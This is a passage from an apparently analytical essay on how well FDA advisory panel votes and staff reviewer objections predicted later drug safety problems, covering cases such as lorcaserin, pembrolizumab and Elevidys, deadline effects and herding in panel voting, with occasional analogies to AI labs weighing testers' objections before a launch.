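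Olaparib is also awkward to classify because the FDA approved it for a different use from the one the panel considered. The panel considered it as maintenance treatment, which aims to keep cancer from returning after chemotherapy has worked, while the FDA approved it for women whose cancer had come back after at least three rounds of chemotherapy. The trial the panel wanted to wait for, SOLO-2, later found that maintenance treatment lengthened the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died from 5.5 to 19.1 months. But in 2022 AstraZeneca withdrew the use that the FDA had first approved, because another trial suggested that women who had already received several rounds of chemotherapy might die sooner on olaparib than on more chemotherapy. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically check whether the FDA approved the same use that a panel had voted on, so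 other overrides in their count may involve a similar change.

The panel that reviewed selinexor was worried about a trial of very ill patients that had no comparison group. A later randomised trial, BOSTON, added selinexor to two other drugs in patients at an earlier stage of the disease. The median time before the cancer worsened was 13.9 months with selinexor and 9.5 months without it. This confirmed that the drug is active against myeloma, but did not show that its benefits outweighed its harms for the very ill patients in the first trial.

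The panel's fear about extended-release hydrocodone may well have come true for some patients. This is hard to measure because people who misuse opioids often take several kinds, and death records seldom identify the brand.

Some of these disagreements were more about acceptable risk than about facts. Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah (2020), in *Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)*, found six cases in which the FDA had gone against its cancer panel. Where the agency was more lenient than the panel, it gave weight to drugs that worked in a new way and offered patients a new option. A panel member and an FDA official could read selinexor's results identically and still disagree about how much risk someone with no other treatment should be allowed to take. A later trial showing how well the drug works wouldn't settle that disagreement.

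### Lorcaserin, and a cancer warning that proved false

Lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug sold as Belviq, is the closest case to a panel naming a harm in advance, but it doesn't count as an override. In September 2010 a panel voted 9 to 5 against it. Members thought the weight loss was modest and worried about tumours in rats that had received the drug. The FDA turned it down.

The company had outside pathologists review the rat tumours again, and it submitted their findings with evidence that less of the drug reached the human brain than the rat brain. In May 2012 a second panel voted 18 to 4 in favour, and the FDA approved lorcaserin the next month. It also required a large trial to check the drug's effects on the heart.

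That trial followed about 12,000 people, half of them on lorcaserin, for a median of more than three years. Cancer appeared in 7.7% of those taking the drug and 7.1% of those taking a placebo. In February 2020 the FDA asked the maker to withdraw lorcaserin because its risks outweighed its benefits. In March 2021 the agency formally found that the drug had left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. NCHR, the research group headed by Diana Zuckerman, complained in June 2022 that the FDA had still not added the drug to the list of withdrawn drugs that pharmacies may not make up to order.

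The first panel deserves some credit for foresight, but less than the story suggests. The rats had developed mainly breast and brain tumours, whereas the cancers that were more common in the trial included pancreatic, bowel and lung cancer. The difference in cancer rates between the two groups was also small. By a simple comparison of the percentages, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The FDA didn't need certainty to act, since a drug with a modest benefit can't justify even a small risk of cancer, but as evidence of the panel's foresight the case is only a probable success.

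The diabetes drug dapagliflozin followed almost the same path. In July 2011 a panel voted 9 to 6 against it, partly because a few more patients on the drug had developed bladder or breast cancer. The FDA refused to approve it, and the company returned with more data. A second panel backed the drug, and the agency approved it in January 2014. The cancer objection turned out to be a false alarm, as a later trial of more than 17,000 people found 26 bladder cancers among those taking dapagliflozin and 45 among those taking a placebo, and almost equal numbers of breast cancers.

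The two warnings would have been hard to tell apart at the time. Both came from a divided panel of specialists in hormones and metabolism, who had to decide whether a small number of tumours was a coincidence. If anything, the warning about dapagliflozin looked more serious, because the cancers were in people. Large trials settled both questions years later, when both drugs were already on sale.

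A new vote doesn't always improve on the old one. Relyvrio, a treatment for the fatal nerve disease ALS, is also on the FDA's list. In March 2022 a panel voted 6 to 4 that its single small trial was not enough. In September 2022, after the company had supplied more analysis and promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed, the panel voted 7 to 2 in its favor. The larger trial failed in 2024, and the company withdrew the drug. The FDA's final decisions on lorcaserin and Relyvrio both count as agreement with its advisers, so a study limited to overrides would exclude them.

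### Pembrolizumab, where the FDA waited

Pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy made by Merck, was already on sale for several cancers when the company asked to extend its use to early triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease. Doctors would give it with chemotherapy before surgery and continue it afterwards. The application relied mainly on the share of patients who had no cancer left in the tissue removed at surgery. An early analysis showed that adding pembrolizumab raised that share by nearly 14 percentage points over chemotherapy alone, but the gain fell to 7.5 points once more patients had reached surgery.

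The panel met on 9 February 2021. Members were reluctant to accept the risk of permanent damage to hormone-producing glands for a shrinking benefit, since many of these patients can be cured without the drug. They voted 10 to 0 to defer a decision until the trial had more results on whether the cancer came back. The FDA rejected the application the following month.

The results arrived within a few months and showed that, after three years, about 85% of patients on pembrolizumab were alive without the cancer having returned or progressed, compared with 77% of the others. The FDA approved the use on 26 July 2021, without asking the panel to meet again. Later follow-up also showed a survival gain, with 86.6% of patients on pembrolizumab alive after five years, compared with 81.7% of the others.

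The wait lasted five and a half months. Based on the five-year figures, about 49 more of every 1,000 eligible patients who had chemotherapy alone because of the wait would die within five years than if they had received pembrolizumab. The actual harm was probably smaller, because some doctors could prescribe the drug before this use was approved.

The panel had good reason to object, because it didn't know how the trial would turn out and wanted to protect patients from lifelong side effects if the drug added little. The FDA had previously approved bevacizumab for breast cancer on an early measure of benefit, then revoked that approval. The delay was short because the decisive trial was already running and close to a result. If the panel had asked for a new trial, the same objection could have delayed the drug by several years.

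### Why the cases don't give a rate

Of the ten drugs in *Unwanted Advice?*, two, aducanumab and panobinostat, left the market without the trials meant to confirm their benefit. That is 20%, but with only ten drugs the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 56%, so the true rate could plausibly be close to zero or more than half.

For comparison, Emory's Goizueta Business School reports that makers later discontinued or recalled 3.4% of panel-endorsed products in one period and 8.6% in another, with different voting procedures in the two periods. Both rates fall inside the interval. If the true failure rate for overridden drugs were 8.6%, two or more failures in ten would occur about one time in five. At 3.4%, they would occur about one time in 23. The overridden drugs may therefore be worse, but the evidence is thin, and the two sets of figures are based on different definitions of failure.

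Changing how a single drug is counted also changes the answer. If the withdrawal of olaparib's first approved use counts as a failure, the count is three failures in ten, and the interval becomes 7% to 65%, which excludes the lower comparison rate. Leaving out flibanserin, because a second panel had supported it, gives two in nine and an interval of 3% to 60%. Using the 20 drugs in Daval and colleagues' longer count would help only a little. If three of them had been withdrawn, the interval would be about 3% to 38%.

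Researchers would need far more overrides to reach a firm answer. If the failure rate for endorsed drugs is known to be 8.6% and overridden drugs fail twice as often, a study would need about 100 overridden drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one override a year, collecting that many would take about a century.

Safety warnings are more common than withdrawals, but they don't solve the problem. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that 71 of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a major safety action. Only three of those drugs were withdrawn, according to AARP. If ten drugs approved against a panel's advice were no riskier than these, we would still expect about three to have a safety action, with a 98% chance of at least one. A critic of the FDA could therefore almost always find a drug that was approved against a panel's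 advice and later got a warning.

Failures are also more likely to be discovered among drugs approved against a panel's advice. The FDA often uses accelerated approval when it overrides a panel, as it did with bevacizumab, olaparib, panobinostat, selinexor and aducanumab, and that route requires another trial. Many drugs that panels endorsed never undergo one. If some of them don't work, nobody may find out, which would make the drugs approved against advice look worse by comparison.

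The FDA disagreed with its panels in three of seven cases in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In two of the three, it approved cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after negative votes. In September 2026 the agency gave accelerated approval to camizestrant, a breast cancer pill, after a panel had voted 6 to 3 that it had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit. In the main result reported by Caffrey (2026) in *FDA Approves Camizestrant for ER+, HER2– mBC With ESR1 Mutations*, the median time before the cancer grew was 16.0 months when doctors switched patients to camizestrant after a blood test found a resistance mutation, compared with 9.2 months when they did not switch.

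One panel member said he would have voted yes if camizestrant had lengthened survival, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote*. The panel that reviewed bevacizumab in 2007 raised much the same objection and turned out to be right. That is a reason to watch camizestrant's survival results closely, but one earlier case can't predict them.

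### What patients would have lost if the FDA had always deferred

Without the overrides, patients in three of the six cases in the table would have lost no confirmed benefit. People with breast cancer, myeloma and Alzheimer's disease would have avoided the side effects of bevacizumab, panobinostat and aducanumab, although the drugs may have helped some of them in ways the trials didn't establish. The new form of hydrocodone spared patients the paracetamol in older hydrocodone pills, but they would have lost little without it because other long-acting opioids were available.

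Of these drugs, selinexor is the one whose delay would most clearly have hurt patients. The FDA first approved it in July 2019 and approved its wider use, based on the BOSTON trial, in December 2020. The first approval was for patients whose cancer had stopped responding to the main treatments and who typically had less than a year to live. About a quarter of those in the original trial responded to the drug. If the first approval had come 17 months later, most people in that position in 2019 would have died before it.

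The harm from deferring on olaparib is less clear. SOLO-2 led to approval for maintenance treatment in August 2017, almost three years after the FDA first approved the drug. Waiting would have kept olaparib from women who might have benefited from maintenance treatment if their doctors had prescribed it before then. It would also have protected women with more advanced disease from a use that AstraZeneca later withdrew because of the survival results.

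Whether deferring to a panel delays a drug or keeps it off the market permanently depends partly on the objection. *Clinical and Regulatory Features of Drugs Not Initially Approved by the FDA* (Wang, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2013) followed new drugs that went to panels between 2007 and 2009. Of those the FDA initially held back over safety, 62% eventually won approval, compared with 8% of those held back over effectiveness. A company can often address a safety concern with a narrower use, a warning or more data, but it has few ways to address a drug's lack of effectiveness.

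We can't infer from the 8% figure how many useful drugs were lost, because it combines drugs that didn't work with drugs whose makers couldn't afford another trial. Approving a drug first gives the maker income to pay for that trial, but the trial may still never be finished, as happened with panobinostat and aducanumab. An AI lab is usually in an easier position than a drug company, because testing an evaluator's specific concern may take days and the existing model stays available in the meantime.

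## Do objections from a regulator's own reviewers predict later safety problems?

The most direct study of this question found that drugs FDA reviewers disagreed about had fewer safety problems after approval than drugs they agreed on, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their objections reliably predicted danger. FDA reviewers are in much the same position as testers inside an AI lab, because they know the product well and work for the organisation that decides whether to release it.

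### How often FDA staff disagree

The FDA must publish its staff's scientific reviews 30 days after it approves a new drug. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues searched the reviews of all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. For 42 of the drugs (24%), they found at least one disagreement among reviewers, or between reviewers and the officials above them.

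Staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug in only a minority of these cases (12, or 7% of all the drugs). They disagreed about the terms of approval for 35 drugs, of which 20 involved safety warnings, follow-up studies or risk-management programmes and 15 involved something else, such as the label's wording. For ten drugs, they disagreed about which patients should get it. Some drugs fall into more than one group.

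In the recorded disputes over approval, the specialists who had examined the data were usually the ones who opposed it. Medical reviewers took part in six disputes and opposed approval in five, and statisticians opposed it in three of their four. Division directors opposed it in one of their nine, and the more senior office directors never did. The sample partly explains this pattern, because the study covered only approved drugs and a director who opposes a drug can usually refuse it.

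Panels and staff tended to find the same drugs difficult. Five of the ten listed panel overrides date from these years. Staff had disagreed about whether to approve two of the drugs, flibanserin and panobinostat, and about lesser matters for omacetaxine and olaparib. The fifth, roflumilast, had no recorded disagreement.

The FDA required a follow-up study or a programme to manage the drug's risks for 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute. MacGregor and colleagues don't report how many of the other 162 drugs had similar requirements, so these may have been normal practice rather than a compromise with the objectors.

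### Disputed drugs had fewer safety actions later

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, counted postmarket safety actions for the same 174 drugs, including stronger versions of warnings already on the label. Of the 42 drugs with a recorded disagreement, 38.1% later had at least one such action, compared with 62.1% of the other 132. Disputed drugs were therefore 39% less likely to have one (risk ratio 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92). They were also more likely to carry a boxed warning from the start (47.7% against 31.1%).

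These percentages correspond to 98 drugs with a later safety action, 16 disputed and 82 undisputed. Reviewers had recorded no disagreement about 84% of these drugs. They also recorded none about lorcaserin, the weight-loss drug that left the market over a possible cancer risk. In these years, a lack of recorded dissent was poor evidence that a new drug was safe.

Investigations of drugs that went wrong can give a misleading impression of how well staff objections predict safety problems, because they don't show how often staff disagree about drugs that turn out fine. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), for example, examined four drugs chosen because they had run into safety problems. GAO found that FDA staff had disagreed about how to respond, including whether the risk from the painkiller Bextra justified a boxed warning.

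Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreements lead the FDA to take precautions at approval, which may reduce the need to act later. For example, a reviewer worried about liver damage might get a warning onto the label, and doctors might then test patients' blood and stop the drug in time. Little harm would appear later, even though the reviewer was right about the danger.

The study doesn't separate objections to release from other disagreements, though. It would also count a case where one reviewer wanted a milder warning than a colleague. The 12 drugs with a dispute over approval are too few to test on their own. If five of them had a later safety action, the true rate could be from 15% to 72%.

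### Did the objections prevent later problems?

A strict label can lower the number of later safety actions without making a drug any safer. If the label already has a boxed warning about bleeding, the FDA does not need to add one when patients bleed. In that case the objections would have led to an earlier warning, which helps early patients, but the low count of later actions would exaggerate how much harm they had prevented.

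A rough calculation suggests that boxed warnings explain only part of the difference. If a boxed warning at approval halved a drug's chance of a later safety action, and disputed and undisputed drugs were otherwise alike, about 52% of the disputed drugs and 58% of the others would have had a later action. That gap is 6 percentage points, compared with the 24 that Eadie and colleagues found. Even if a boxed warning ruled out any later action, the gap would be only about 14 points. The rest must come from ordinary label warnings, narrower uses, chance, or other differences between the drugs.

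Follow-up studies are an unlikely explanation. In an analysis by Doernberg and colleagues (2025), as summarised in the managed care journal AJMC, drugs approved with a required study reached their first safety action in about a third of the time that other drugs took. These studies are meant to find problems, so if disputed drugs had more of them, we would expect earlier safety actions, not fewer. However, the FDA may order studies mainly for drugs it already suspects, in which case the studies themselves may not cause the earlier action.

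In the same analysis, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach a first safety action, probably because problems take longer to show up when few people use a drug. Reviewers may well disagree more often about such drugs, since their trials tend to be small. If so, the disputed drugs would look safer than they were.

The comparison leaves out drugs that the FDA refused, so the most successful objections aren't counted. The disputed drugs that remain are those whose problems the managers thought were small or manageable. This could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Closing the gap would require adding about 27 refused drugs to the disputed group, all of which would have needed a safety action if approved. The FDA refuses many drugs because they don't seem to work, so 27 such drugs are unlikely.

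The written record also leaves out some disagreements, as MacGregor and colleagues acknowledge. If these omissions were random, some disputed drugs would be counted as undisputed, making the two groups look more alike than they are. But staff may be more likely to record disputes that ended in a compromise over the label, in which case the recorded disputes would be the ones the FDA had handled best. Future researchers may find fewer disputes of any kind, because the FDA has moved towards publishing one integrated review of each drug instead of separate reviews by each discipline.

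Finally, safety actions are an imperfect measure of harm. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 drugs approved in the European Union from 2001 to 2010. The French regulator issued safety notices for 50 of them and the Spanish regulator for only 21, a gap that is unlikely to reflect a difference in how dangerous the drugs were in each country. Many safety actions are also fairly minor. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way later had a safety action. The FDA added to the ordinary label warnings for 33 drugs, while six got a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

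Eadie and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their data can't separate it from these alternatives. One way to test it would be to divide the disputes by subject. If drugs that staff argued about only because the benefit was doubtful also had fewer safety actions, precautions would be a poor explanation, because the objectors hadn't asked for any.

### Eteplirsen and Elevidys

The best-known recent cases in which a senior FDA official overruled the staff involve two Sarepta Therapeutics treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. Patients lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and both treatments are meant to give them a working form of it.

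The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016, after a panel had voted against it. The agency's scientists objected because they saw too little evidence that the drug worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them and granted accelerated approval, BioPharma Dive reported. She had cited concern that refusal could threaten the manufacturer's financial survival, according to Forrest and colleagues. That might matter to patients waiting for the company's other treatments, but it has no bearing on whether eteplirsen worked. In June 2024, the trial to confirm the drug's benefit was still unfinished, so the staff's objection had been neither confirmed nor refuted.

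Elevidys is a gene therapy that uses a virus to carry instructions for a shortened dystrophin into the muscles. In 2023 three separate staff reviews (clinical, clinical pharmacology and statistical) did not recommend approval. An outside panel had voted 8 to 6 in favour, so the approval went against the staff reviews but not the panel. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, granted accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds only in his *Center Director Decisional Memo* of June 2023. A trial of 41 boys had shown no benefit overall, but in that age group the treated boys gained an average of 4.3 points on a scale of movement, compared with 1.9 for those on placebo. The trial's plan had not included a separate test of this age group, and Marks had dystrophin measurements for only eight treated boys in it.

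A larger trial of 125 boys then failed on its main measure. After a year, the treated boys were ahead of the placebo group by 0.65 points on the same scale, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). In a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, from June 2024, Marks acknowledged the failure but found other results "compelling". Treated boys had improved more than the placebo group by 0.64 seconds in getting up from the floor and by 0.42 seconds in walking or running ten metres. Marks gave the therapy full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

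Three review teams and two of Marks's senior deputies had disagreed with him. *Top FDA official overrules staff to approve gene therapy that failed trial* (2024) quotes the statisticians' conclusion that the results "do not suggest there is substantial evidence to support the effectiveness" of the wider use. The clinical and clinical pharmacology teams came to much the same conclusion in a joint review.

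In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta suspended US distribution for patients who can't walk, and in November the FDA (2025) removed that use from the label. It also added a boxed warning about liver failure and ordered a study that will follow 200 patients for at least a year.

The deaths don't confirm the staff's objections quoted above, because those were about benefit. Marks wrote in both memos that he agreed with the reviewers' conclusions on safety. A study designed like that of Eadie and colleagues would still count Elevidys as a disputed drug with a later safety action, and a reader of the totals might mistake it for a successful warning.

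Despite the agreement on safety, no one had good evidence of it for boys who couldn't walk. Marks called those data "limited". The main group of these patients had only six people, and none had a serious adverse event. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in ten, a group of six will show no serious harm about half the time (0.9^6 is about 53%). One of the 63 treated boys in the larger trial, which involved boys who could walk, had also had a serious liver injury, a hint of possible risk.

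The staff's objection could still have prevented harm. A treatment that doesn't help patients can't justify even a small risk of killing them, so reviewers who doubt the benefit have good grounds for refusal even if they don't foresee liver failure. If Marks had followed their advice in 2024, boys who couldn't walk would have received Elevidys mainly in trials. It's uncertain whether both boys would have lived, because the FDA received reports of fatal liver failure from trials as well as from ordinary use. Likewise, an AI tester who says that an update offers users very little has given the lab a reason to accept less risk, even without naming a harm.

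### Approvals made just before a deadline

Reviewers need time to settle a disagreement, and the FDA's time is often limited. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. That deadline was later set at ten months for most drugs and six for high-priority ones.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline later had severe safety problems, meaning a new boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

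Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's records. The finding still held after the correction, but the ratio between the two rates fell from nearly five to three.

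*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a later study, covered more drugs and more kinds of safety problem. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with all the others, 337 drugs in total. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal figure is probably less reliable, because withdrawals are rare.

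Deadline pressure may not be the reason drugs approved near a deadline have more safety problems. Reviewers can approve a straightforward application early, while a doubtful one is more likely to take until the deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), led by Nicholas Downing, gives this explanation some support. Among the 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but those that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the usual rate, so a quick review doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for differences between the drugs by comparing near-deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and the results were similar. That makes deadline pressure a more likely cause,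 though the two sets of drugs came from different periods and may have differed in other ways.

If deadlines do cause some of these problems, they may do so by rushing the final weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label. In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried about having too little time for debate and about a "rush to finalize drug labels". A hurried label might omit a warning that an objector had asked for, and the agency would have to add it later. This would fit the idea that well-handled objections prevent later safety actions, but it is a guess, because Carpenter's team didn't record whether staff had objected to the drugs.

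Carpenter led five of the 15 studies in Forrest and colleagues' review of what influences FDA approvals, so confirmation from other researchers is especially useful. Besides Downing's study, there is *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), which covers informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About 20% of drug approvals come in a surge before the December holidays, and the researchers linked these drugs to more adverse outcomes, including deaths. An AI lab that has announced a launch date puts itself under similar pressure and may have only days to deal with a tester's objection.

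## Does the way objections are collected change what they are worth?

A lab with only days to deal with an objection must judge quickly how seriously to take it, and that depends partly on how the lab asked for its testers' views. If five testers object but four of them had already heard the first one complain, those four may just be repeating the first objection. Some of the best evidence comes from the FDA's panels, because the agency changed how they vote in 2007 and published full transcripts of meetings from before and after the change.

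### Why the FDA stopped taking votes in turn

Until mid-2007, panel members voted aloud in turn, so everyone after the first voter knew how some colleagues had voted. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the member who had to vote first at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, who said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Early votes can sway later ones even if everyone behaves sensibly, an effect economists call herding. Suppose good and bad drugs are equally common, each panellist privately reaches the right view 80% of the time, and the first two vote yes. A third panellist who leans towards no now has two opinions in favour and one against, all equally reliable, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the drug is good and it is reasonable to vote yes. The fourth panellist then sees three yes votes that reflect only two people's judgement,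 and the third panellist's doubts don't appear in the count.

FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives herding as a reason for the change to simultaneous voting, and notes that panels often vote in front of a passionate audience. It also warns that a remark during the voting could change how members understood the question, so that they were no longer all answering the same one. Under the new procedure, the panel discusses the matter and settles what the question means, and then everyone votes at once. Members then state their votes aloud for the record and can explain them.

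The FDA ruled out secret ballots for its advisory committees because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, found no sign that anyone had seriously considered secret ballots, even though they are a traditional way to protect voters from outside pressure.

### How often panellists followed earlier votes

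Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to August 2014. In their model, each member forms a private impression of the drug and votes yes if that impression is favourable enough. Some members rely only on their own impression, while others also consider the votes they have already heard. The votes after 2007 show how members behave when they can't see each other's choices. The order of the earlier votes helps to show how seeing those choices affected members.

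The researchers estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account. About 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. On a standard panel of 11, that is an average of one vote per question, enough to turn a 10 to 1 result into a unanimous one. In simulated panels facing an evenly balanced question, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%.

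The 9% figure depends on the model, which treats members' private impressions as independent even though they all sat through the same presentations. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%), so a lab should be particularly careful to make sure that testers brought in for a single launch don't hear other people's verdicts first. Voting one after another did the most damage when members' information was imprecise, and a tester's impression of a chatbot is usually imprecise.

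Voting at the same moment doesn't remove every influence on panel members. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members whose seats led them to speak later in the discussion were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have steered the discussion and persuaded most members, but the study covers a single panel and doesn't establish the cause.

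### What happened to the discussions

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, looked at what members said before they voted. It covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, with 1,091 votes. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% afterwards. After adjustment for differences in the products, questions and panel members, the estimated fall was from 44.5% to 32.1%.

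They also measured how varied each discussion was. Software turned every word in a transcript into a point in a space with 100 dimensions, placing words with similar meanings close together. The researchers then calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread:

*D* = ln *λ*₁ + ln *λ*₂ + … + ln *λ*₁₀₀,

where each *λ* is the variance of the words in one direction. A meeting that covered trial design, side effects and how doctors would use the drug should have a higher *D* than one that discussed only side effects. After the change, *D* rose by about 3.3, which means that the variance in each direction grew by an average of about 3.3%.

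The increase is modest, but members' behaviour also changed in ways that fit it. The share of questions that mentioned a fellow panellist by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect to hear their colleagues' votes have less reason to draw out their views beforehand, and that without that help members needed to learn more from the discussion.

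The researchers attribute 52.5% of the fall in unanimous votes to these more varied discussions. The remaining effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Herding may still have mattered, because the 95% interval for that effect includes the whole of the original fall. A harder case could also produce both a more varied discussion and a split vote, without one causing the other.

### Did the panels' advice improve?

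The study followed 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. The figures Emory's business school reports for panel-endorsed drugs come from this group. The table gives the published counts and two rows calculated from them, for boxed warnings at approval and at any time.

| Outcome | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
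| Boxed warning at approval | 39% (27 of 70) | 53% (77 of 145) |
| New boxed warning later, among drugs approved without one | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| Stronger boxed warning later, among drugs approved with one | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |
| Boxed warning at any time | 59% (41 of 70) | 57% (83 of 145) |

The fall in withdrawals is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in new boxed warnings. But the share of drugs that ended up with a boxed warning hardly changed, because more drugs carried the warning from the start.

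Earlier warnings help patients, and better panel discussions may have contributed to them. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and it may have become quicker to require boxed warnings for other reasons. The panels didn't become stricter, since they recommended 67% of the drugs they considered before the change and 72% afterwards.

The later drugs had also been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to emerge. To allow for this, the researchers used survival models, which compare how quickly events occur. Only one of the three models gave a statistically significant result, a 94% lower rate of new boxed warnings with simultaneous voting. That figure is probably too high, because the model adjusted for more than a dozen factors using only 20 warnings. The estimated rate of withdrawals was also lower with simultaneous voting, but very uncertain, and the estimated rate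 of stronger boxed warnings was higher.

All the panels switched at the same time, so there is no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on financial conflicts of interest around then, and Susan Moffitt's findings suggest this could also have improved the panels' advice. The Management Science researchers adjusted for the size of members' conflicts, and their main results held when they used only the three years on either side of the change. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the new procedure revealed more disagreement, but only suggestive evidence that it led to safer drugs.

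### How much a split vote tells us

The FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones, according to the same study. When a panel is divided, officials may see the evidence as finely balanced, or they may find it easier to go against the panel.

We can't tell from either explanation whether the dissenters tend to be right. No published study appears to have tested whether drugs that panels endorsed 8 to 6 later cause more harm than those they endorsed 14 to 0. The Management Science researchers had the vote counts and the later outcomes, but they compared the two voting procedures, not narrow and wide margins.

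Individual cases can't show whether dissenting votes predict a drug's failure. Advisers voted 18 to 4 in favour of lorcaserin and 7 to 2 in favour of Relyvrio, and both drugs later left the market. People remember these cases because the drugs failed, and nobody keeps a list of drugs that had a few votes against them and turned out well. A proper test would have to include those drugs and allow for any precautions that dissenters had won, such as a stronger warning.

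A test of how informative dissent is should analyze votes from before and after 2007 separately. If herding hid about one vote per panel, some of the older unanimous results included a panelist who disagreed, and combining them with newer results would make dissent look less informative than it is.

### How wording can change the count

Daval and colleagues thought that differences in question wording might have influenced the votes they counted, but left the question to future research. In the Management Science study, panels were more often unanimous on positively worded questions, such as whether a company had adequately shown that its product was safe, than on questions about whether the product raised concerns. This result was only weakly significant (*p* < 0.10), and it concerns how often members agreed, not which way they voted.

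In its 2008 guidance, the FDA tells officials to avoid leading questions and double negatives, and to answer questions about the wording before the vote. If the wording still causes trouble, the panel can vote again on a reworded question. These precautions can't help if the question is clear but isn't the one that matters. The RP1 panel, for instance, voted on the trial results, not on whether the FDA should approve the drug.

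A lab can easily change how a tester's opinion is counted by changing the question. Suppose a tester finds a new model slightly too agreeable but hasn't seen it do anything dangerous. Asked "Is this model good enough to release?", the tester might say yes. Asked "Did you notice anything we should investigate before release?", the tester would also say yes. The first answer would count as support for the launch and the second as a reason to delay it.

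### Financial ties

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If members without ties voted yes 60% of the time, these two groups would vote yes about 69% and 88% of the time.

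Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. This may be because experts who work for many firms don't depend on any single one. But companies may also choose advisers who already like their products, in which case the tie would not have caused the favourable vote.

Other research is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval, and members' expertise mattered more than their ties. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether conflicts were linked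 to members' votes. The evidence on public speakers at the meetings was much more consistent. Those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

A modest bias can decide a close vote. Before the July 2026 meeting on peptides, BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses. The panel then backed two of the peptides by 8 votes to 6, with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. If two of the yes votes had been no votes, the panel would have opposed them.

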